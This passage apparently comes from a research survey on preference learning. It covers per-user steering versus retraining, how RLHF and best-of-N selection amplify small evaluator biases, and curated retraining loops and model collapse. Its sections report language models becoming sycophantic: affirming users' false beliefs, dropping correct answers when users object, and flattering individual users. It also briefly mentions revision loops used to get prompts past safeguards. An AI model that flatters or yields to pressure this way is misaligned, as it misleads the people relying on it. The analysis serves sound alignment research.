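People took part only in small checks. A panel of seven preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the strongest alternative in 11 of 15 pairs. Three other people edited summaries to match a preference the researchers gave them. Neither check tested whether the method could learn people's own preferences.

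Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two ways to give a model memory of its user. One put the last five edits into the prompt, and the other kept a running list of preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both were better than no memory after a single edit. The researchers then asked people to adapt ten summaries for either children or busy managers, and analysed the results of 30 participants. The five-edit method brought no significant improvement during the session. The running list did, but the eight people using it had mostly deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou did not trust the result. They concluded that neither method was worth the extra computation.

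The study did not test CIPHER itself, because its simpler methods could not match preferences to similar documents. The sample was also small, with 30 people left after 34 of the 64 who finished were excluded. But the study gives good reasons to expect smaller gains with people than with simulations. GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Some of the written preferences were also too vague. One correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it gave no length, and later summaries stayed just as long.

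### When steering becomes retraining

GitHub's Copilot, an assistant for programmers, suggests code that the user can accept, change or reject. A programmer who corrects a suggestion steers the next one by giving Copilot new context. In March, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that starting April 24 it would train its models on interactions from individual accounts unless users opted out. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions* (2026), the data include outputs that users have accepted or modified. Company accounts are exempt.

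The same correction can therefore steer today's session and retrain a later model. The Decoder reports in *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* that training on interactions by Microsoft employees had already raised the rate at which users accepted suggestions, which gives GitHub a good reason to want the data. But retraining changes the properties in the first table. The correction now affects other people, and deleting it from the user's history doesn't remove its effect on weights that have already changed.

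Stored outputs also reflect the steering that produced them. For example, a writing assistant might have notes to use bullet points for 30% of its users and use them in 10% of drafts for everyone else. If everyone accepts their drafts, 37% of the stored drafts will have bullet points (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). A model trained to imitate these drafts without seeing the notes will learn to use bullet points 37% of the time, including for people who never asked for them. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping each user's notes with the outputs in the training data, or by excluding outputs that the notes influenced.

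### Reversibility and narrowing

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues argue that steering a model with written preferences is safer, as well as cheaper, than fine-tuning it for each user. Companies test a model extensively before releasing it, and fine-tuning could invalidate the results. Written preferences don't change the tested weights, and users can read and correct what the preferences say.

The first part of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the tests usually cover the model without a particular user's notes, and those notes also change its behaviour by design. Savytski and colleagues warn that someone could use a revision loop to adjust prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards, though they did not test this.

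Reversibility is a stronger argument for steering, but retraining can sometimes be undone too. OpenAI, for example, replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. The main difference is that undoing retraining is up to the company, while users can undo steering themselves if the notes are visible and they see a reason to change them.

Stored preferences affect which outputs users get to judge, so users may not see the kinds of output they rejected earlier. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that suggests pieces of earlier prompts and gives a piece lower priority in similar situations if the user often rejects it. Suppose a writing assistant with a similar rule starts by offering a counterargument in half of its drafts and halves that rate after every rejection. After four rejections, it offers one in about 3% of drafts. A user who rejected those four only because they were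 in a hurry would then wait an average of 32 drafts for another chance to accept one.

The same thing can happen with a taste for agreement or praise, and it may be harder to notice than a fault in a retrained model. Users and journalists discuss a new model that flatters everybody, but the company's standard tests may miss an assistant that has learned to flatter one person, and that person may be pleased. Editing the weights for one user would not avoid this problem. *PersonaEdit* lists amplifying users' biases among the risks of its own method, although its experiments did not cover preferences that change over time.

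Steering therefore limits how far a mistake spreads, but it doesn't protect users from the effects of their own earlier choices. In Lin and colleagues' result with ν, the search did worse when it never tried anything unfamiliar, which suggests a partial remedy. A system with a memory could let old notes expire, or it could occasionally show the usual draft beside one written without notes, so that the user could compare the two before deciding whether to keep the preference.

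## How optimisation enlarges a small evaluator bias

The evaluators described earlier choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If a generator that flattered in half of its answers only matched this preference, it would flatter in 55% of them. RLHF can raise that share to 70%, 90% or nearly 100% using the same judgements.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that optimisation can enlarge an evaluator preference between two outputs. If a share s of evaluators prefers the first output, training multiplies its starting probability by s^(1/β) and the other's by (1 − s)^(1/β), where 1/β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the two to add up to one. Suppose 55% of evaluators prefer the first output and the generator initially produces it 50% of the time. With a pressure of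 1, its share rises to 55%, matching the evaluators' preference. With a pressure of 5 it rises to 73%, and with 10 to 88%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, a pressure of 10 to 100. At a pressure of 10 and the same 50% start, an output that 80% of evaluators prefer would make up 99.9999% of what the generator produces.

Real training is often less extreme, because it stops before the optimum. The optimisation pressure from a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

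Amplification means that a trait has become more common than it was in the starting generator. A model may flatter users only because the starting generator already did, so identifying amplification requires measurements from before and after training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) made such measurements on 13 saved versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions to test two forms of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear, even when that is wrong.

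In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. In the other test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason. Base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. The tendency to give in to objections therefore comes from post-training, but the shift towards a claim in the prompt was already there. This doesn't yet show that evaluators' preferences caused models to give in, because post-training also includes imitation of example answers.

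### From a preference to a reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the most complete account of how preferences could cause it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Evaluators slightly favour answers with some trait, such as agreement with the user.
2. The reward model learns to give such answers higher scores.
3. Optimisation shifts probability towards whatever goes with high scores, including the trait.

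*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, provides the best-known evidence that evaluators favour agreement. The team had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the flattery example is realistic. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though evaluators also rewarded truthfulness.

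Newer evidence makes the preference for answers that agree with the user look weaker and less general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated evaluator to grade how much the answers in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the answer that agreed more 35.5% of the time and the one that agreed less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

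The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, evaluators favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but slightly favoured the less agreeable one in Community Alignment. It therefore seems wrong to say that people in general reward flattery. But the argument that optimisation enlarges a small bias requires only a small preference for agreeable answers on some prompts, which two of the three datasets contain.

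For the second step, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and evaluators whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model then scores agreeing answers higher than corrections by the evaluators' average log-odds of choosing agreement. For the 55–45 split in favour of flattery, the difference is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The formula averages log-odds, not wins, so a few answers that almost always lose can outweigh many that win slightly more than half the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections.

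### The covariance result

To see what optimisation does with a given reward, let g(y) be 1 if answer y has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the weight by which training multiplies the answer's starting probability, and let E₀ stand for an average over the starting generator's answers. The optimum of RLHF is p(y) = p₀(y) × w(y)/Z, where Z = E₀[w], so the trait's new frequency is E₀[g × w]/Z. Subtracting the old frequency, E₀[g], gives

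E₀[g × w]/Z − E₀[g] = (E₀[g × w] − E₀[g] × E₀[w])/Z.

The expression in brackets on the right is the covariance of g and w, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to have larger weights. This is the paper's central result:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β))/Z.

(Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the pressure itself, so their formula has βr where this one has r/β.)

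For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in frequency is q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where q is the trait's starting frequency, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it. Suppose a generator flatters in 20% of its answers, flattery adds 0.20 to the reward and the pressure is 5. Flattering answers then get a weight of exp(0.20 × 5), or about 2.7, and the others get a weight of 1. Z is about 1.34, so the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.7/1.34, or about 0.20, and flattery rises from 20% of answers to about 40%.

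The same result is easier to see in odds. The odds of flattery start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by 2.7 to give 0.68, a frequency of 41%. Even large differences in quality between answers don't change this frequency if quality is unrelated to flattery, because they raise m₁ and m₀ by the same factor.

The table shows how the same 55% preference plays out with other starting frequencies and pressures.

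| Flattery before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 | Pressure 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.27% | 0.74% | 96% |
| 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the starting generator never flatters (q = 0), training can't introduce flattery, because it only rescales the probabilities of answers the generator already gives. If the generator always flatters (q = 1), there are no neutral answers to take probability from. In both cases q(1 − q) is zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) derives the same result for a pair of responses and notes that minority opinions missing from the starting model stay missing.

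Shapira and colleagues add that a starting model confident enough to ignore the user's opinion is almost immune, since its q is close to zero. The second row of the table shows that this holds under mild pressure but not under strong pressure. In practice, a very rare trait may still not be amplified, because training uses a limited number of sampled answers and the trait may not appear in any of them.

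The formula also shows why the average reward can mislead. In the example where one agreeing answer in ten was terrible, agreeing answers had the lower average reward. But at a pressure of 5, training gives each of the other nine a weight of about 7.6 and almost eliminates the terrible one, so agreement that started at 20% would rise to 63%. The average reward determines whether agreement rises or falls only when the pressure is very weak. Under strong pressure, a few excellent corrections can also make correction more common, even if most corrections score poorly.

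### Amplification by selection

Best-of-N selection has a similar formula. Let U(y) be the share of the starting generator's answers that score no higher than y. If no two answers tie, then

change in the trait's frequency = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

An answer wins if it beats all N − 1 others. It beats each with probability U, so it wins with probability U^(N−1). With N = 1 there are no other answers, so the change is zero.

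Selection depends only on the order of the scores. If 20% of answers are flattering and they all score even slightly higher than every non-flattering answer, best-of-4 picks a flattering answer whenever at least one of the four is flattering. That raises the frequency of flattering answers to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and best-of-16 raises it to 97%. If answers also vary in quality, with a standard deviation of 1, a flattery bonus of 0.20 changes which answer is selected only when the top scores are close, and best-of-4 raises the frequency only to about 23%.

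### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user higher on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's position and 64 under instructions to stick to the facts. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

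The team then applied best-of-N selection to a different generator. A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This was partly expected, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But it wasn't guaranteed, because the answers used for sorting came from another generator and the formula depends on what each generator tends to produce. A version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

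These results mainly support the third step of the argument. The experiments did not measure what evaluators prefer, and the team acknowledges that the instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging tone, which the reward models could have scored higher in its own right. On most prompts, the reward was higher for the correction, and optimisation made the generator more truthful on those prompts.

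Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked the effect during training, though with automated evaluators. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model under a rubric that rewarded the value and another under a rubric that rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

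That is the steady growth the theory predicts, but it is far smaller than the jump from 20% to 41%. By the end, the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had also searched for values that would produce the effect, and with 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The 41% is better read as an example of what a plausible bias can do under a given pressure than as an estimate of what happens in a typical model.

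In 2023, Sharma and colleagues selected the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, using the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Stronger selection made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what users wanted to hear. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. The covariance result helps explain the difference. The covariance depends on the prompts and the starting generator as well as the reward, so the same reward model can increase a trait in one setting and reduce it in another.

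### A minimal penalty on agreement

A developer could respond by reducing the pressure, but that would also give up much of what training gains. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction. They look for the generator closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, as measured by the KL divergence, that agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary RLHF will produce it if the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

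penalty = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀.

In the flattery example, m₁/m₀ is about 2.7 and β is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.20. This exactly cancels the bonus and keeps flattery at 20%. Since all flattering answers lose the same amount, training still favours the better ones over the worse ones and keeps most of its other effects. On prompts where training already reduces agreement, the penalty is zero.

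The penalty removes only the deference that training adds. If base models already defer to claims in the prompt, as Yao and colleagues found, that deference will stay at its old level. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not test it, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

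A more basic limit is that developers have to know about the trait and be able to measure it. For agreement, they need to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. An answer can endorse a belief implicitly, for example by leaving out the main objection. If the detector missed such answers, optimisation would favour replacing open agreement with implicit agreement.

Lamparth and colleagues show that even a penalty on something as easy to measure as length can have unintended effects. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, four times each. The penalties shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels,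 so the penalty was responsible. It may have discouraged caveats because they make answers longer.

Blocking one trait that a reward model favours shifts the optimisation pressure onto other traits that go with a high reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They prove that the usual check, testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, cannot distinguish a successful correction from a substitution. Telling them apart requires optimising a generator against the corrected reward model and measuring several traits in its output. They reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish that it had succeeded.

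### Traits that accompany good answers

The covariance can be positive even if evaluators don't care about the trait. Suppose half of a generator's answers are good and half are poor, and evaluators choose a good answer over a poor one 80% of the time. Of the good answers, 30% open by restating the question, compared with 10% of the poor ones. Evaluators are indifferent to these openings. At a pressure of 5, good answers get about 1,000 times the weight of poor ones and make up nearly all of the output, so the share of answers that restate the question rises from 20% to 30%.

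No evaluator has made a mistake, and the reward model may be perfect. Whether the increase is a problem depends on why the trait accompanies quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of length, which often comes with useful detail, so penalising length could make answers worse. Restating the question probably doesn't help the reader, but an increase to 30% does little harm.

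The harm can be greater when the reward model rewards the trait itself. With a perfect reward, training can make the openings only as common as they are among the best answers, which is 30% here. But if the reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers higher for restating the question, training will also favour the habit among equally good answers, and its frequency can approach 100%. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that RLHF can strongly amplify a trait that evaluators don't favour if better answers tend to have it.

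Developers can separate the two cases with rewritten pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. If the reward model prefers the version with more of the trait, it is rewarding the trait itself. Developers can also train the model on such pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes work that attributes reward models' reliance on irrelevant traits to an average bias towards the trait and to the trait's correlation with real quality. Training on ties, which teach the model that the trait makes no difference, reduced this reliance overall.

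### Would better evaluators solve the problem?

Shapira and colleagues say that optimisation doesn't create the bias. If evaluators had no preference for flattery and flattery was unrelated to quality, a reward model that learned their preferences correctly would give flattery no extra reward, and no amount of optimisation would make it more common. This partly supports the objection that the loop is working as it should and the fault lies with people who like flattery.

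Some improvements in evaluation may be fairly easy to make. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who share a misconception tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this idea, although the datasets differ in many other ways. Having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would be a simple test, but it wouldn't solve the problem completely. Sharma and colleagues found that even independent crowd workers became less reliable at choosing the truth over a convincing falsehood as the misconceptions got harder.

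Better evaluators would remove the first step of the argument but not the second, because reward models add errors of their own, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found. They trained their reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated trait lost, which reduced how often the models disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Replacing people with automated evaluators would not have been safe either, because the language models they tested as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, whereas people had split about evenly on flattery.

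Optimisation also requires evaluators to be unrealistically neutral. At a pressure of 10, evaluators who prefer the flattering answer just 50.7% of the time raise flattery from 20% of answers to 25%. Even with 10,000 labels, a developer could not reliably tell such evaluators from perfectly neutral ones. A bias this small would hardly matter if developers only reported the result, but in a closed loop, training raises the odds of that preference to a power that developers choose.

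Optimising less would reduce this effect, but it would also weaken the process that turns a slight preference for accuracy into a strong habit of accuracy. As a compromise, Slocum and colleagues suggest separate settings for the KL penalty's two effects, which are keeping the generator close to its starting point and preserving variety. At one extreme of these settings, the generator's outputs roughly match the proportions of evaluators' preferences. With β at 0.1, flattery in the example would then rise from 20% to 52% instead of 65%, without the need for a flattery detector.

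In their experiments, however, answers got worse near that extreme, and an intermediate setting worked best. They think this is partly because some of the disagreement in preference data is random error, which a generator should ignore. When people disagree because a minority wants something different, the same training removes what that minority wanted from the output.

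## What repeated rounds do to bias and diversity

Midjourney, an image generator, produces four images for each prompt, and users request a larger version of the one they like best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that images users enlarged went into JourneyDB, a public dataset. Anyone who trains an image model on JourneyDB is therefore, intentionally or not, training it on the taste of Midjourney's users.

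In a curated retraining loop, the generator produces a few candidates, someone picks one (the curation step), and the next generator learns to imitate the picks and produces the next candidates. There is no reward model or KL penalty, and training never uses the rejected outputs. The loop can form without anyone organising it, when people post the generated pictures they like online and a company includes them in its next training set.

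### Curation and model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when generators train repeatedly on model outputs that nobody has selected. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), the standard source, reported that rare kinds of output disappear. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found at least eight definitions of the term, ranging from any loss of performance to a rapid and catastrophic one.

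The results also depend on the data. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) retrained image generators on their own unselected outputs. Handwritten digits stayed recognisable but became repetitive. With more varied photographs, most objects disappeared within five rounds, leaving simple textures and blobs of colour.

Collapse and curation can both destroy variety, but in different ways. Suppose 20% of a generator's outputs have some trait A, and the next generator trains on 2,500 unselected outputs. The share of A in that sample will typically be off by about 0.8 percentage points, in either direction. If each generator exactly reproduces the share in its sample, these errors accumulate over very many rounds until either every output has the trait or none does. The chance that every output ends up with A is 20%, the same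 as its starting share. Larger samples slow this drift.

Curation, by contrast, shifts the share in the same direction every round, and larger samples make this shift more reliable rather than reducing it. Over many rounds, it therefore acts like evaluator bias rather than evaluator noise.

Real generators don't copy their samples exactly, so retraining can shift a model toward one side even when nobody selects the samples. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a small language model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.8% of test pairs about gender after further training on human text, and in 61.3% after a round of training on generated text. Nobody had selected the generated text, so a growing bias in a retrained model doesn't by itself show that evaluators caused it.

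### A 55% preference over many rounds

Suppose people choose between two candidates, and when exactly one of them has trait A, they pick it 55% of the time. If p is the current share of outputs with the trait, both candidates have it with probability p², and exactly one has it with probability 2p(1 − p). The share among the picks is therefore

p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p).

If the next generator reproduces the picks exactly, the trait's share rises from 20% to 21.6% after one round. Most developers wouldn't notice a change that small, but the same formula applies to the new share in the next round. The trait passes 50% in the 15th round and 90% in the 36th, and its share approaches 100%. People's preference stays at 55% throughout, but they have fewer and fewer chances to pick an output without the trait.

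The share rises faster when each choice includes more candidates. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, the first round raises it to 22.5%, and with a very large number, to 23.4%.

| Rounds | Two candidates | Very many candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | 93% |
| 50 | 98% | over 99.9% |

### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues proved that this happens in general. In their model, people choose among K candidates, and each candidate's chance is proportional to exp(r), where r is its hidden reward. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. They assume that the rewards never change and that each new generator reproduces the distribution of the picks perfectly. Their central result is that in every round

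rise in the average of exp(r) ≥ ((K − 1)/K) × Var(exp(r))/exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that the starting generator's outputs can reach. In the example, trait A is worth log(55/45), or 0.20, so exp(r) is 1.22 with the trait and 1 without it. The formula guarantees a rise of at least 0.0032 in the first round, and the actual rise is 0.0036.

The variance matters because people can only select among outputs that differ. If all the candidates are equally good, the choice is random and nothing changes on average. The variance is small when few outputs have the trait, largest when half do, and small again when nearly all do, so the share of outputs with the trait rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

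The average reward cannot rise forever, so the variance in reward that drives the loop must shrink to zero. The generator ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward. If several kinds of output tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions to one another, so some variety can survive, but only among outputs that people like equally well.

With a very large number of candidates, the result has a familiar form. Each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so after t rounds

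p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z.

This is the solution to the RLHF problem with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of curation have the same effect as one RLHF optimisation at a pressure of 10, which is why flattery reached 65% in the earlier table and trait A reaches 65% in this one. The covariance formula also applies, with t in place of 1/β. A developer chooses β in RLHF, but in a curated loop the pressure rises by one every round until someone stops the loop. When the training data comes from the web, there may be no one keeping track of the number of rounds.

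### Airplanes and confident pictures

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They trained an image generator on 50,000 of the photographs. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images, a program kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. The program chose randomly, favouring images that a classifier rated as likely to show an airplane. The generator collapsed to producing airplanes.

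The program picked all of these images, and its preference was far stronger than most human ones. Given a clear airplane and a clear cat, it would choose the airplane more than 99% of the time. The experiment confirms where the loop ends but gives little idea of how long real users would take to get there.

In a second version, the program was set to favour images that the classifier was confident about, rather than any particular class. The ten classes still became more unequal with each round, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A company that kept only the sharpest or clearest pictures could lose whole subjects in the same way, even if nobody preferred one subject to another.

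The people choosing the images may also be unrepresentative. The raters for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, another dataset of rated images, were mostly from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds, according to documentation cited by Ferbach and colleagues. A reward model trained on their ratings helped select images for LAION-Aesthetics, a much larger collection.

### Several tastes at once

These results assume that everybody shares one reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a loop can preserve variety without outside data if people's preferences differ. In its model, a fraction q of the choices follows one group's preferences and the rest follow another's. The generator settles on a mixture of both groups' favourites. The first group's favourites make up a share close to q if each group clearly prefers its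 own favourites to the other's, and if outputs that neither group especially likes don't become more common.

The CIFAR-10 experiment was repeated with several target classes. With one preference, the final generator was about as varied as one that produced a single class. With two equally common preferences, it was as varied as one that produced three classes equally often, and with five preferences, it was as varied as one that produced more than five. But when one of two preferences accounted for only 30% of the choices, variety fell almost to the level of a single preference.

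The number of candidates probably matters as much as the mix of evaluators. In the earlier chatbot example, 70% of evaluators prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones. With two candidates, the detailed answer wins 66% of the mixed pairs in every round, so brief answers disappear. With a very large number of candidates, brief answers settle at 25% of the output, because people who like them can nearly always find one to pick, even after they have become rare. With four candidates, the minority's taste survives only if the minority makes up more than 30% of evaluators.

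The proof by Falahati and colleagues works with very large numbers of candidates, while most real interfaces offer two or four. Their result is a good reason to show people more options, but it is less reassuring about existing loops.

### Reference data and its price

The usual remedy is reference data, which comes from outside the loop and makes up a share ρ of the training data in every round. If 20% of the reference data has trait A, the new share with two candidates is

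0.2ρ + (1 − ρ)(p + 0.1p(1 − p)).

When half the data is reference data, the trait's share rises to 20.8% after one round and settles near 21.7%, where the picks raise the share as much as the reference data lowers it.

Ferbach and colleagues proved two general results about such mixtures when the reference data matches the starting generator. The average of exp(r) stays above its starting level, so people still get some of what they want. The generator also stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data, provided that ρ is greater than (K − 1)/K. This threshold is one-half with two candidates and three-quarters with four, although the example above shows that a smaller ρ can be enough. In their experiment with confident pictures, where two-thirds of the training data was real, the ten classes remained roughly equal and the reward rose before levelling off.

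But reference data limits every change, including the ones people want. Suppose 20% of a generator's pictures of people have correctly drawn hands, and users pick the picture with good hands 80% of the time. Without reference data, the share of pictures with good hands passes 90% after six rounds, but it never exceeds a third when half the data is reference data. The next table shows where each trait settles.

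| Reference data | Trait A (55% preference) | Good hands (80% preference) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 93% |
| 10% | 42% | 86% |
| 20% | 28% | 70% |
| 50% | 22% | 33% |

A moderate share of reference data is a reasonable compromise because it restrains weak preferences much more than strong ones. Stopping early would do even better. After six rounds without any reference data, 92% of pictures have good hands and only 31% have trait A. A company can stop its own loop early, but nobody can stop the loop that runs through the web. Stopping early also works only if the preference for the wanted change is stronger than the preference for the unwanted one, and people may prefer a convincing falsehood more strongly than an accurate caveat.

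Another option is to accumulate data, adding to the training set instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which this made collapse less severe. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that it can prevent collapse even as the original data becomes a vanishing fraction of the total. They also showed that when certain conditions fail, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even with the original data still in the set.

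Their proof concerns unselected data, but accumulating data also slows the effects of curation. Suppose each generator trains on the original data plus an equally large batch of picks from every round so far. Trait A then reaches 23% after ten rounds, compared with 40% when each round's picks replace the previous ones. It keeps growing, but more and more slowly, reaching about 28% after 100 rounds. Good hands reach 45% after ten rounds, so accumulation also delays improvements.

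Reference data isn't neutral either. It keeps trait A near 20% because 20% of the reference data has the trait, whether or not that is the right amount. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the contents of the reference data as something to design. Their algorithm chooses the reference data's mix and share together to preserve a given level of diversity at the lowest data-collection cost. They also proved that a large enough share of reference data leads to a single stable end point, even if people's preferences change as the model changes.

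Finding suitable data may get harder. A photograph collection from 2015 contains almost no generated images, but a new one may contain many that people have already curated. Watermarks could help developers filter these out, if the companies that make generators add them to their images.

### When models train on one another's outputs

In a single loop, more curation gives people more of what they pick. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. They prove that the two models will settle at a single stable point if the share of real data is high enough for both. They measure alignment as a model's average reward on a fixed set of test inputs at that point, and study how it changes when one model's curated share increases.

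A hypothetical example shows how more curation can backfire. Users of a captioning model prefer vivid captions, and the ones they pick are one unit more vivid than average but also one unit shorter. An image model trained on these captions produces images that are 1.5 units plainer for each unit of lost length. The captioning model then learns from those images, and its captions become 1.5 units less vivid. Overall, captions end up 0.5 units less vivid, even though users picked the more vivid ones.

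Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a caption model and an image model, and get the same −0.5. The simpler version above settles under repeated retraining, but with their numbers retraining would never reach the stable point, because a small deviation from it grows by about 64% in each full cycle.

The main experiment used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. One model's reward favoured warm colours and the other's favoured cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real and half curated, and the researchers varied how much of the curated data came from the other model's loop. They then raised the warm model's curated share from 50% to 60% and compared the results after 54 rounds.

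When the warm model took at most 30% of its curated images from the other loop, adding more curated images increased its reward. When it took more than 30% and the cool model relied less on the warm one, adding more reduced the warm model's reward, because many of the added images came from a loop that favoured cool colours. In a third case, the warm model took 70% of its curated images from the other loop and the cool model took 80%. Both rewards stayed low, and adding more curated images made little difference, because the two preferences had largely cancelled each other out.

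The preferences came from a formula and were direct opposites. Many of the final images were little more than blurs of a single colour. Zhang and colleagues call the experiments stress tests and existence proofs, which seems right. They show that more curation isn't always better, but not how often it makes results worse in practice. Milder conflicts of this kind could arise when, for example, a company that wants short answers trains on text from a chatbot whose users prefer long ones.

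The usual tests of a model on its intended task can also miss the damage. In another experiment, two small language models trained only on data from each other. One summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, but its behaviour on the other model's inputs shifted considerably.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* that models can become more alike when they train on one another's outputs, even without curation. How much more alike they become depends on which models train on which others' outputs.

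### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a habit spreading through reused outputs is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) reports that users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after its release in November 2025, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

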